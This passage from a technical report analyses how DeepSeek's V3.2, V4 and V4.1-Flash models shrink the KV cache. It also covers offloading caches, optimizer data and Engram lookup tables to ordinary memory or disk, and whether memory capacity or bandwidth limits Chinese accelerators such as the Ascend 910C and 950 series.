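DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a small search step, which DeepSeek calls the lightning indexer, in front of MLA. Each layer stores an extra index key of 128 numbers for every token. When the model writes a new token, each layer does the following:

1. It calculates a set of short index queries from the new token.
2. It compares them with the index key of every earlier token and gives each token a score.
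3. It picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. It runs normal attention on those tokens alone.

The score for an earlier token *s* is:

**score = Σ wₕ × max(0, qₕ · kₛ)**

Here *qₕ* is the query of index head *h*, *kₛ* is the token's index key, and *wₕ* is a weight that the model calculates from the new token. V3.2 has 64 index heads, so scoring one token takes 64 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 operations per layer. Full MLA attention takes 128 × 2,176 = 278,528 operations, about 17 times as many.

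Reading only selected entries saves bandwidth and arithmetic but no memory capacity. Every full entry has to stay in memory because the next token may need a different selection, and the index keys make the cache slightly larger. Since no entries are discarded, a passage that the indexer misses at one step is still available at the next.

The indexer also has to score the whole text for each new token. At a million tokens, this takes about 1 trillion operations across V3.2's 61 layers, far more than the 74 billion the model needs for its weights.

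### V4: merging neighbouring tokens

DeepSeek-V4 shortens the list itself. It replaces MLA with two kinds of compressed attention, which alternate through nearly all of the model's layers.

Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. The entry is a weighted average, with separate weights for each of the 512 numbers, so the model can take some features from one token and some from another. Neighbouring entries overlap because each draws on eight tokens, its own four and the four before them. An indexer like V3.2's then scores the merged entries and picks the best 1,024 in V4-Pro, or 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. At a million tokens, the indexer scores 250,000 entries instead of a million, using 4-bit arithmetic.

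Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them without an indexer. These layers give the model a coarse view of the whole text, while the sparse layers attend to selected parts in more detail.

Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged. Otherwise, a new token couldn't attend to the tokens just before it until their group was complete. This part of the cache has a fixed size, so it makes up little of the total in a long text.

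V4 saves space in two other ways. Each cache entry serves as both key and value for all heads, and most of its numbers take 8 bits, with 16 bits only for the 64 that encode position. *DeepSeek-V4* reports the combined effect at a million tokens. V4-Pro needs 10 percent of V3.2's cache and 27 percent of its arithmetic per new token, although it uses more weights. V4-Flash needs 7 percent of the cache and 10 percent of the arithmetic.

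### V4.1-Flash: sharing between layers

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, but needs only about a quarter as much cache. It combines three changes.

The first is an encoder-decoder split, which mainly saves arithmetic in prefill. The model's first 20 layers form the encoder and its last 20 the decoder. In an ordinary model, each layer calculates its cache entries from its own input, so every prompt token has to pass through all the layers. V4.1-Flash calculates the decoder's long-range entries directly from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens can stop after layer 20. As a result, the model uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill, compared with 16 billion in decode.

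The decoder still needs its own record of the most recent tokens. Calculating that record exactly would require running the prompt's last 2,560 tokens through the decoder, because each of its 20 layers attends to the previous 128 tokens. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and reports a negligible effect on answers.

The second change is sharing between layers. The first two layers see only recent tokens, and the other 38 need a long-range cache, but just four of those store one:

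- In the encoder, 18 layers form three groups of six. The first layer of each group stores a cache and selects entries from it, and the other five reuse both the cache and the selection.
- In the decoder, all 20 layers share one cache. Five of them make their own selections, and each of the other 15 reuses the latest one.

Reusing selections saves bandwidth because the layers that do so don't have to read the index keys. DeepSeek also limits the search in the decoder. The first decoder layer scores the whole text and marks up to 2,048 blocks of eight entries as candidates. The next four selecting layers search only these candidates, at most 16,384 entries, however long the text is.

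The third change is a 4-bit cache. DeepSeek adapts the model to the rounding during post-training, whereas Ni and colleagues rounded a finished model. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss. It stores the position numbers in the same 4-bit format as the rest. The model rescales each entry before storing it, so no number can exceed about 22.6, which rules out the most extreme outliers. The cache for the latest 128 tokens stays at 8 bits because rounding harmed it more.

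These settings account for the 890 bytes exactly:

- An entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, which take 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scales, for a total of 288.
- Its index key has 128 numbers at 4 bits, which take 64 bytes, plus 4 bytes of scales, for a total of 68.
- The encoder's three caches merge tokens in pairs, so they add 1.5 entries per token. The decoder's cache doesn't merge them and adds 1.
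- The total is 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token.

V4.1-Flash therefore merges tokens much less than V4 does. It saves space by storing entries in fewer layers and with fewer bits. V4-Flash has about 5.4 entries per token across all its layers, at up to 644 bytes each.

### Cache and arithmetic at a million tokens

The next table compares the four models for one user with a million tokens of context. The percentages for V4 and the 890 bytes for V4.1-Flash come from DeepSeek. The other figures are estimates based on the models' published dimensions. The amounts read include the index keys.

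| Model | Weights used per new token | Cache stored | Cache read per new token | Arithmetic per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 37 billion | about 50 GB | about 8 GB | 100% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | about 5 GB | about 0.7 GB | 27% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | about 3.5 GB | about 0.5 GB | 10% |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 0.89 GB | about 0.2 GB | about 4% |

The KV cache for a single conversation of one million tokens with V3.2 would fill more than three of the H100's 16 GB memory stacks. With V4.1-Flash, one stack could hold the caches of 17 such conversations.

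For V4.1-Flash's arithmetic, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that going from 4,000 to a million tokens adds only a quarter to the work per new token. Adding up the operations gives about 39 billion at 4,000 tokens and 49 billion at a million, counted as 8-bit operations, which agrees with that figure. The same method gives about 307 billion for V4-Pro and 113 billion for V4-Flash, in line with DeepSeek's percentages. (Some of the drop from V3.2 to the two Flash models comes from their using fewer weights.)

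DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, which is reasonable for a chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast. An H800 would have to do the index scoring in 8 bits, but even then the work would grow by only a bit over half, instead of a quarter, for a text 256 times as long.

### Do these models miss details?

V4 can lose a detail from much earlier in the text in two ways. Merging tokens may blur it, or the indexer may not select the entry that contains it. V4.1-Flash reduces the first risk because its decoder keeps a separate entry for every token, but it may increase the second. V4-Flash's sparse layers make 21 selections per new token, each of 512 entries that represent about 2,000 tokens. V4.1-Flash makes eight selections, and each of the five in its decoder covers 512 tokens. If the first decoder layer leaves a passage out of the candidates, no later decoder layer can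 find it for that new token.

DeepSeek tested V4 at a million tokens on two benchmarks. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third poem about the same animal. In CorpusQA, the model must answer questions that require evidence from many documents. DeepSeek ran V4-Pro and V4-Flash at their highest reasoning setting and tested the two American models itself.

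| Model | MRCR at 1M tokens | CorpusQA at 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

These are good scores for a model that reads less than a gigabyte of cache per token, and they suggest that merging and selection don't ruin retrieval. But *DeepSeek-V4* describes retrieval as very stable only up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that. V4-Pro's MRCR score also drops from 83.5 to 44.7 without reasoning. This may be because a model that reasons first gets many more chances to select the right passage, although reasoning could help a model with full attention in the same way.

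The comparison with other companies' models can't separate the effect of the cache from the models' other differences. A better test would train the same model with and without compression. DeepSeek came closest with V3.2, which added sparse attention to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and found no substantial loss on short or long texts. That result supports selecting which tokens to attend to, but it doesn't test merging tokens or sharing caches between layers, because V3.2 does neither.

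The evidence for V4.1-Flash at extreme lengths is weaker, because *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no retrieval test at a million tokens. It does report results on LongBench-V2, which asks multiple-choice questions about long documents, for models tested before post-training. V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7, V4.1-Flash 45.2 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4.1-Flash did slightly better than V4-Flash with a quarter of the cache, though it also had more weights and newer training data. It was more than 6 points behind V4-Pro, so DeepSeek's description of it as fully on par with its predecessors is too generous for long texts. V4-Pro has almost three times as many weights, which could explain the gap even if the smaller cache did no harm.

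V4.1-Flash outscored both V4-Pro and V4-Flash on programming tasks. It completed 74.2 percent of DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 62.7 percent for V4-Pro and 54.4 percent for V4-Flash. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which sets long jobs on a computer's command line, it completed 30.0 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for V4-Pro and 7.6 percent for V4-Flash. Careless 4-bit rounding ruined Kimi-K3's performance on these kinds of tasks, so the scores are good evidence that DeepSeek's rounding is sound. They are weaker evidence that the model retains rare details, because an agent that misses something can often open the file again.

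DeepSeek found no systematic decline in its internal tests, but it says selection errors could still harm the model in cases it hasn't tested. An independent retrieval test of V4.1-Flash at several lengths up to a million tokens would be much more informative than another programming benchmark. For now, the model looks safe for most long-context work but unproven where a user needs one exact clause or number from a very long text.

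### When a smaller cache speeds up decode

Even when compressing the cache doesn't reduce quality, it doesn't always make the model noticeably faster. When the text is short, the weights make up nearly all of the data read at each decode step, so shrinking the cache barely changes the total.

The context length at which the two are equal, as calculated by Singh, comes from a simple division:

**crossover length = bytes of weights ÷ (users × cache bytes per token)**

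For one user of Llama-3-70B, dividing the 140 GB of weights by 327,680 bytes of cache per token gives the 427,000 tokens mentioned earlier. With 32 users, the cache matches the weights in size when each user reaches about 13,350 tokens.

If a method makes the caches *c* times smaller, the most it can speed up a decode step is:

**speedup = (W + K) / (W + K / c)**

*W* is the size of the weights and *K* is the total size of the caches at 16 bits. With 128,000 tokens of context per user, *K* is 41.9 GB for one user, and compressing the cache to 2 bits, which makes it eight times smaller, gives a speedup of 181.9 / 145.2, or 1.25 times. For 32 users, *K* is 1,342 GB and the speedup is 4.8 times. Two papers could therefore report very different gains for the same method because they used different batch sizes. Both speedups are upper limits, since they ignore the time needed to unpack the compressed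 numbers.

The speedup for a fixed number of users understates the benefit of compressing the cache, because the freed memory can hold caches for more users. NVIDIA's B200 has 192 GB of memory, enough for the weights of Llama-3-70B and one 16-bit cache of 128,000 tokens, which together take up 182 GB. A 4-bit cache would speed up that one user by only 1.21 times. But four 4-bit caches would fit in the same space as the 16-bit one. Each step would still read 182 GB, so the chip could serve four users at the speed it previously served one, producing four times as many tokens in total.

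With DeepSeek's latest model, it takes far more cached tokens than before for reading the caches to take as long as reading the weights. If V4.1-Flash stores its weights at about half a byte each, as V4 does for its experts, a decode step for one user with a million tokens would read about 8 GB of weights and only 0.2 GB of cache. A large batch would use nearly all the experts and so read about 276 GB of weights. Reading the caches would then take as long as reading the weights only with roughly 1,500 users at a million tokens each.

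Shrinking the cache below that point would do little to speed up each step. It would still save HBM, because the caches of those 1,500 users would fill about 1.3 TB, nearly five times as much as the weights.

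## Can ordinary memory stand in for HBM through offloading?

Offloading keeps data in a server's ordinary memory or on its disks and copies it to the accelerator when needed. This works for data that the accelerator rarely needs, and for small pieces that the system can identify early enough to fetch in advance. Model weights fit neither description during decode, and the cache of a running conversation usually doesn't either, because the accelerator rereads it for every token.

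### The tiers and the links between them

A server has much more ordinary memory than HBM, and even more disk space. The server used in *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026) has four NVIDIA H200s with a total of 564 GB of HBM, about 2 TB of ordinary memory, and solid-state disks of 3.5 TB each. Huang and Liu estimate that ordinary memory costs 10 to 100 times as much per byte as the disks.

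The table shows how long one accelerator would take to read DeepSeek-V3's cache for 131,072 tokens (9.2 GB) from different places. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's processor and its accelerators, and NVLink is NVIDIA's faster link between accelerators.

| Where the data is | Speed | Time to read 9.2 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own HBM | 3,200 GB/s | 3 ms |
| Another accelerator's HBM, over NVLink | 900 GB/s | 10 ms |
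| The server's ordinary memory, over PCIe Gen5 | 64 GB/s | 144 ms |
| Another server's memory, over a 400-gigabit network | 50 GB/s | 184 ms |
| The server's disks | 25 GB/s | 368 ms |

The NVLink and PCIe speeds come from Singh. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) gives the disk speed, which is the combined rate for all the disks in an older 16-chip server. If decode had to fetch this cache over PCIe for every token, that user would get at most 7 tokens a second, even without counting the time to read the weights.

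The PCIe link between ordinary memory and the accelerator limits offloading more than the speed of the memory does. Sixteen DDR5 modules at 51 GB/s each can supply 816 GB/s to the server's processor, about thirteen times what PCIe can carry to an accelerator. Some systems therefore run part of the model on that processor instead of moving the data.

Transfers can also fall well short of the rated speed. Yu, Dong and Liao (2026), in *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU-GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference*, measured transfers on an NVIDIA A100, which has an older PCIe link. Data in one continuous block, locked in place in memory, moved at 25.4 GB/s. The speed fell to 10 GB/s without the lock, and to 4.6 GB/s when the data lay in short, separate pieces.

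### When a transfer can be hidden

An accelerator can copy data and calculate at the same time, so a transfer costs nothing if it finishes before the calculation running alongside it. When that calculation uses the data being moved, this requires:

**operations per byte moved ≥ C / L**

*C* is the chip's operations per second and *L* is the speed of the link. The ratio *C*/*L* is the ridge point calculated with the link's speed instead of HBM's bandwidth. For an H100 on a 64 GB/s link, it is about 15,500 operations per byte, compared with 295 for HBM.

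With 2-byte weights, the chip performs one operation per byte for each token, so it would have to process about 15,500 tokens each time it loaded the weights. Training and prefill can do this, but decode would need about 15,500 users generating text at once. Attention over the KV cache performs only 8 operations per byte for Llama-3-70B and 242 for MLA, far below the 15,500 needed, and adding users doesn't close the gap.

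Smaller transfers can run during unrelated work, such as the calculations of earlier layers, without adding delay. During a decode step of 30 milliseconds, a 64 GB/s link can carry 1.9 GB. But the system has to identify the data it needs early enough to fetch it in time. A mixture-of-experts model selects the experts for each layer from that layer's input, so the system can't identify the experts for layer 14 until layer 13 has finished.

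### Offloading in training

Optimizer data is a good candidate for offloading because training uses it only once per step. Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, kept the 2-byte weights on the accelerator and moved the other 14 bytes per weight to the server's memory. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The accelerator runs the forward and backward passes and sends each gradient to the server's memory as soon as it is ready.
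2. The server's processor updates the weights, using optimizer data that never leaves the server's memory.
3. The server sends the new weights back to the accelerator.

Only 4 bytes per weight cross the link in each step, 2 in each direction. The processor's work doesn't grow with the amount of text in a step, so it takes up a small part of the total time when batches are large.

On one V100 with 32 GB, this method raised the largest trainable model from 1.4 billion weights to 13 billion. A 10-billion-weight model trained at 40 trillion operations a second, compared with 30 trillion for a 1.4-billion-weight model trained without offloading. Larger models tend to use a chip's arithmetic units more fully, so the higher rate doesn't mean that offloading sped up training, but it does show that the transfers slowed training little.

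ZeRO-Infinity extended offloading to the weights, the activations and the disks. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate its cost when transfers and calculations don't overlap:

**efficiency = I × L / (I × L + C)**

*I* is the number of operations per byte moved, and efficiency is the share of time the chip spends calculating. At 50 percent, the transfer and the calculation take equally long, so a system that overlaps them perfectly could hide the transfer. For a V100 doing 70 trillion operations a second, they reach these requirements:

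| Data | Operations per byte moved | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | tokens per chip in each step | 70 GB/s |
| Optimizer data | a quarter of that | 1,500 GB/s |
| One saved activation per layer | 24 × model width | 1–4 GB/s |

The optimizer figure is very high, but many servers can supply it together because each updates only its own share of the weights. With 64 servers of 16 chips each, the combined transfer speed between server memory and chips was over 3,000 GB/s. In a test on 512 V100 chips, the system reached 40 percent of their peak computing speed.

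Activations need so little bandwidth here because ZeRO-Infinity uses full recomputation. Keeping all of a layer's activations takes about 17 times as much space, and the link is then too slow. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), on software for training mixture-of-experts models, reports that the developers tried offloading activations but gave up because PCIe was too slow. Eight accelerators would have sent about 3 TB of activations a second to the server, or 375 GB/s each, roughly six times what a PCIe Gen5 link can carry. A faster link wouldn't have been enough, because the server's memory can't take in 3 TB/s either.

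Researchers still use offloading to train large models on a single server. *OOM* (2026) reports training mixture-of-experts models 1.58 times as fast as offloaded FSDP on an H100, and 4.08 times as fast on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Both systems use offloading, so the results don't show how much slower either is than training in HBM.

For a Chinese laboratory with a large cluster, the amount of HBM that offloading frees on each chip depends on how many chips already share the optimizer data. At the standard 12 bytes per weight, V3's optimizer data would take up about 4 GB of the 80 GB on each of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, so moving it to ordinary memory would free only 5 percent. V4-Pro's optimizer data would take up about 19 GB on each of the 1,000 Ascend 910Cs used to post-train it, a little more than one HBM stack.

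In the Ascend case, each chip would exchange 6.4 GB per step, which takes 0.1 seconds at 64 GB/s, and the steps in that run lasted about 27 seconds. Offloading optimizer data could therefore save about one HBM stack in eight on a cluster of that size, with almost no slowdown.

### Storing caches between requests

An AI agent resends its whole history each time it returns with the result of a task. The operator can either recalculate the KV cache for that history or save the cache and load it back. Loading requires one transfer per request instead of one per token.

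For Llama-3-70B and a history of 128,000 tokens, Singh calculates that a B200 would need 25 seconds to rebuild the cache but only 0.66 seconds to load it over PCIe. Loading would still be faster even if it took several times longer than calculated. Several serving systems already move caches this way, including Mooncake, which Moonshot AI developed for its Kimi chatbot.

DeepSeek keeps caches on disk for at least 72 hours, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. DeepSeek stores only the long-range entries there, at 890 bytes per token. At that size, a 3.5 TB disk holds about 3,900 conversations of a million tokens each, and loading one conversation over a 64 GB/s link takes about 14 milliseconds.

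The entries for the latest 128 tokens are bulkier and useful only for minutes, so DeepSeek keeps them in a pool that uses a tenth of each server's ordinary memory. If they have expired, the model rebuilds approximate versions from those 128 tokens alone, a shortcut it also uses in its decoder. In the V4 models, such entries took up nearly half of the disk cache.

Huang and Liu measured how much a cache in ordinary memory helps when HBM is scarce. They ran 256 agent sessions of V4.1-Flash on four H200s and limited the cache in HBM to 1.5 million tokens, so paused sessions often lost their cached data. They then added a second cache of 185 GiB (about 199 GB) in ordinary memory.

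| Measure | HBM cache only | With a second cache in ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| Input found in the cache | 62% | 76% |
| Output | 700 tokens/s | 956 tokens/s |
| Wait for a first token, slowest tenth of requests | 38 s | 24 s |

With the HBM cache doubled to 3 million tokens instead, the system found 77 percent of its input there, and adding ordinary memory brought no further gain. For this workload, ordinary memory was about as good as another 1.5 million tokens' worth of HBM. An operator with plenty of HBM would gain nothing from adding ordinary memory, but Chinese operators are more likely to be short of HBM.

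### Running experts and attention on the server's processor

Moving the main weights to ordinary memory works much less well. V4.1-Flash has about 307 GB of weights outside its lookup tables, and a decode step serving many users reads nearly all of them. Huang and Liu calculate that four PCIe links would need 1.2 seconds to transfer those weights, while the decode steps they measured took 11 to 43 milliseconds.

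KTransformers and similar systems avoid some of this traffic by running part of the model on the server's processor. Typically, the processor handles the experts that few tokens currently need, and the accelerator handles the busy ones. This lets a large model run on one accelerator, but training limits the number of rarely used experts. DeepSeek adjusts the routing during training to spread the work evenly among experts.

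The accelerator also runs experts better than the processor does. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, with four requests of 2,000 tokens each. When they enlarged the cache on the accelerator from 2 GB to 11 GB and moved more experts to the server to make room, decode took 51 percent longer. They concluded that the cache should be moved out of HBM before the experts are.

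Their system, WriteScope, therefore splits attention between the server's processor and the accelerator. The processor handles some of the cached tokens where they are, while the accelerator loads and handles the rest. Attention produces a weighted average, so each side can compute its own average and total weight, and the accelerator can combine them exactly. The processor sends only these small results across the link, not the keys and values it used.

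The best split depends on the model, the number of users and the length of the text. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the processor's share ranged from zero to 62.5 percent. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology tested WriteScope on an A100 limited to 32 GB of memory, with up to 32 requests of 32,000 tokens each. At 8,000 tokens or more, WriteScope was 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as four other offloading methods. KTransformers often failed to run at these lengths, even with twice the memory for its cache.

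These gains are relative to other systems that were also short of HBM, so they aren't evidence that offloaded attention can match attention in HBM. Offloaded experts and an offloaded cache also compete for the same link. In one test, loading the next layer's cache while the experts were running cut the transfer speed from 25.4 to 14.9 GB/s and more than doubled the time for attention.

Sparse attention might change this. In V4.1-Flash, the entries selected for a new token total only 1.2 MB. An operator could in principle keep the index keys in HBM and fetch those entries from ordinary memory. But each selection becomes known just before a layer needs it, so the chip would have to wait for eight short transfers per token. DeepSeek keeps the whole cache of a running conversation in HBM.

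### Engram: lookups known in advance

DeepSeek designed Engram to avoid this timing problem. It gives the model large tables of learned numbers and uses the text itself to determine which rows to read. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced the method, and V4.1-Flash uses a slightly simplified version. For each token, an Engram layer does the following:

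1. It takes the last two, three and four tokens, such as the words of a name or a common phrase.
2. It turns each of these sequences into eight row numbers with fixed formulas called hash functions, which gives 24 in total.
3. It reads those rows from the table, at 264 bytes each.
4. It compares them with the model's current representation of the text and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1, so that the model can ignore rows that don't fit the context.
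5. It adds the result to that representation.

Choosing which expert to fetch requires a calculation inside the model, but Engram row numbers depend only on the tokens. The system can therefore work them out before the first layer runs and fetch the rows while the earlier layers are calculating. The fetches are also small. V4.1-Flash has two Engram layers, so each token needs 48 rows, or less than 13 KB, from tables totaling 203 GB.

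Cheng and colleagues stored a table with 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory and ran 512 requests of 100 to 1,024 tokens on an H800. Adding the table lowered output from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens a second (1.9 percent) for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 6,316 to 6,140 (2.8 percent) for one with 8 billion. These losses include the time taken by Engram's own calculations, because the models in the comparison had no table.

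Engram would save much HBM only if its tables replaced some of a model's other parameters instead of adding to them. Cheng and colleagues also tested this by moving parameters from unused experts to the tables, while keeping the total number of parameters and the arithmetic per token fixed. Models did best with 20 to 25 percent of these inactive parameters in the tables. Even with about 60 percent there, they matched a model that had only experts. These models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the same shares may not hold for a model the size of V4.1-Flash.

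The tables seem to hold mostly facts. A trained model with its tables switched off kept only 29 to 44 percent of its score on factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. Tables in ordinary memory could therefore replace some of the experts that store knowledge, but a model still needs experts for reasoning.

### What the lookups cost in V4.1-Flash

V4.1-Flash's two tables hold 196 billion parameters, about a quarter of the model's total. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says DeepSeek fetches their rows from server memory in the background. The tables feed layers 1 and 14, counting from zero. In Huang and Liu's measurements, a fetch could take about 0.3 milliseconds for layer 1 and 9.3 milliseconds for layer 14 before it delayed the model.

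Reading the rows from ordinary memory takes 0.02 to 0.16 milliseconds, which is within both limits. Reading them from a disk takes 2 to 4 milliseconds with 128 sessions running, which is fast enough for layer 14 but too slow for layer 1. The table shows how much longer a decode step took than it did with both tables in the server's ordinary memory, for 128 sessions on four H200s.

| Location of the tables | Agent tasks | Chat |
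|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 in ordinary memory, layer 14 on one disk | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Both on one disk | +6.4% | +7.2% |
| Both on four disks | +2.6% | +2.6% |
| Both on four disks, with a 1 GB cache in HBM | +0.7% | +1.7% |

The small HBM cache helps because agents keep returning to the same names and file paths. It held 74 percent of the rows an agent needed, but only 35 percent of those needed in ordinary chats. Huang and Liu also put the tables in another server's memory and found no measurable slowdown at 128 or 256 sessions. Two groups of four accelerators could share one copy of the tables.

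Fetching data early also helps other designs. *TF-Engram* (2026), which adds tables to a trained model without retraining it, reports that moving a table to disk cut output from 481 to 439 tokens a second. Predicting which rows the model would need and fetching them early raised it to 462.

DeepSeek still keeps Engram's tables in HBM during training, divided among the accelerators. It also keeps them in HBM while the model generates answers for reinforcement learning, because the servers could otherwise run out of ordinary memory. Engram therefore saves HBM mainly when DeepSeek serves users.

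### Is ordinary memory plentiful in China?

China has much better access to ordinary memory than to HBM. The December 2024 rule doesn't restrict DDR5 or LPDDR5 modules, and CXMT makes both in large amounts. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) forecasts that CXMT will be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. DDR and LPDDR brought in roughly 99 percent of CXMT's revenue in 2025.

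Still, this memory is in short supply. Wang and colleagues expected world supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027. CXMT's average price more than quadrupled over three quarters up to early 2026, rising by 63, 68 and then 57 percent. Its memory was only 5 to 10 percent cheaper than its foreign competitors', so Chinese buyers get little protection from the shortage.

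HBM also competes with ordinary memory for wafers. CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary memory as from a wafer of HBM, and earns higher margins on ordinary memory. If the government pushes CXMT towards HBM, as Wang and colleagues expect, HBM could take up a fifth of its wafers by the end of 2028. Accelerators like the Ascend 950PR, which appear to use LPDDR-type memory directly, add to the demand for ordinary memory from the remaining wafers.

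A laboratory short of ordinary memory can keep much of this data on disk. DeepSeek already does this with saved caches, and Huang and Liu cut the server memory used by V4.1-Flash from 223 to 34 GiB by moving both lookup tables to disk. The price of ordinary memory is therefore a bigger obstacle than its availability, and it matters mostly for uses that need that memory's speed, such as running attention on the server's processor.

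### How much HBM this frees

When serving V4.1-Flash, an operator can move the lookup tables and the caches of paused conversations out of HBM. The 307 GB of other weights and the caches of running conversations have to stay. In training, an operator can move out the optimizer data and a small saved activation per layer, but not the weights in use.

With its tables in HBM, V4.1-Flash takes up 510 GB, which would leave only 2 GB free across four Ascend 910Cs. With the tables moved to ordinary memory, it fits on three, with 77 GB to spare. The saving per chip is smaller in a large service, because many chips share one copy of the model. Spread over 64 chips, the tables would take up only about 3 GB on each.

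Using three chips instead of four also removes a quarter of the memory bandwidth. Almost none of the data read in a decode step comes from the lookup tables, so moving them doesn't make up for the loss. With a large batch and short texts, where reading the weights takes most of the time, each step would take about a third longer.

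## Is capacity or bandwidth the harder limit for Chinese accelerators?

During decode, bandwidth is usually the harder limit when the model's weights fill less than about half of the system's memory. Capacity matters more when the weights take up a larger share, or when the model uses sparse attention and reads only part of what it stores. Prefill and most training are limited mainly by arithmetic speed, so slower memory affects them much less.

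### Five accelerators compared

The table covers the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, and its successors, the 950PR and 950DT. It also includes the H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, and the B300, one of NVIDIA's two main chips of 2026. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| Accelerator | Capacity | Bandwidth | 16-bit operations per second | Ridge point | Time to read all memory |
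|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 781 trillion | 244 | 40 ms |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 500 trillion | 313 | 80 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 500 trillion | 125 | 36 ms |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 148 trillion | 37 | 24 ms |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2,250 trillion | 281 | 36 ms |

The Ascend chips' memory figures and the B300's bandwidth come from Epoch AI, and the B300's capacity comes from the cloud provider Spheron. Three of the arithmetic figures are assumptions. Huawei advertises 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each of the two 950 chips, and the table uses half that rate at 16 bits, which is the usual ratio. For the B300, the table uses the older B200's 16-bit rate. In 8-bit arithmetic, the ridge points would double for every chip except the 910C, which has no built-in support for the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses.

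If a chip's memory is full of data that every decode step needs, the time taken to read it limits a 950PR to 12.5 steps a second and a 910C to 25.

Suppose a service promises each user 20 tokens a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. In that time, a 950PR can read only 80 GB of its 128 GB of memory, so the other 48 GB can't hold data needed at every decoding step. A 910C could read 160 GB, more than it holds, so it runs out of capacity first. At 50 tokens a second, all five chips run out of bandwidth first.

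The 950DT has half the capacity and half the bandwidth of the B300, but less than a quarter of its 16-bit arithmetic. That fits the view in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei competes better in memory-limited inference than in training. Assuming prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, Epoch AI finds that the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. The comparison won't hold for long, because NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, reaches 22 TB/s.

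### DeepSeek-V3 on sixteen chips

Sixteen chips with 128 GB each have 2,048 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB with 8-bit weights, which leaves 1,377 GB for caches. At 131,072 tokens and 16 bits per number, one request needs 9.2 GB of cache with MLA. The same request would need 32.7 GB if the model used eight-group GQA instead.

| Attention design | Bandwidth per chip | Requests that fit | Time per step | Total output |
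|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | 1.6 TB/s (950PR) | 149 | 80 ms | 1,860 tokens/s |
| MLA | 3.2 TB/s (910C) | 149 | 40 ms | 3,725 tokens/s |
| GQA with eight groups | 1.6 TB/s (950PR) | 42 | 80 ms | 525 tokens/s |
| GQA with eight groups | 3.2 TB/s (910C) | 42 | 40 ms | 1,050 tokens/s |

These ideal bounds assume that the chips read memory at full speed, keep only one copy of each cache, need no working space and lose no time exchanging data. They also assume that each step reads every weight, which is nearly true with 149 requests. With 42 requests and random routing, though, each step would use only about three quarters of the experts in each layer, which would raise the GQA figures by about 9 percent.

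MLA on the slower 950PR still produces 1.8 times as much as GQA on the faster 910C, so for this workload, switching from GQA to MLA more than makes up for losing half the bandwidth. But a laboratory that already uses MLA can't gain from that switch, and for it the 950PR is half as fast as the 910C.

The gap widens if users expect a minimum speed. At 20 tokens a second for each user, the sixteen 950PRs could read only 1,280 GB per step. After reading the weights, they would have enough bandwidth left for 66 requests, or 1,320 tokens a second in total. The 910Cs could still serve all 149 requests, at 25 tokens a second each.

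Arithmetic is not the limit in any row of the table. For MLA, each new token takes about 2.3 trillion operations, nearly all of them for attention over the long cache. A step with 149 requests therefore takes 43 milliseconds of arithmetic on the 950PRs and 27 on the 910Cs, less than the 80 and 40 milliseconds needed to read memory. The margin on the 910C is thin because it would have to sustain 69 percent of its rated arithmetic speed to finish within the reading time, and real systems often fall short of that. GQA needs only about 2 milliseconds of arithmetic per step on the 910Cs.

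Arithmetic would limit the 950DT, Huawei's decode chip, more than bandwidth would. Sixteen of these chips could hold 177 requests and read their whole memory in 36 milliseconds, but the arithmetic would take 51 milliseconds. Total output would be about 3,480 tokens a second, slightly less than with the older 910C, even though the 950DT has 25 percent more bandwidth. The 950DT is therefore a poor match for DeepSeek-V3's attention, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. It suits newer DeepSeek models better because they do much less attention arithmetic per token.

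### When more capacity helps more than more bandwidth

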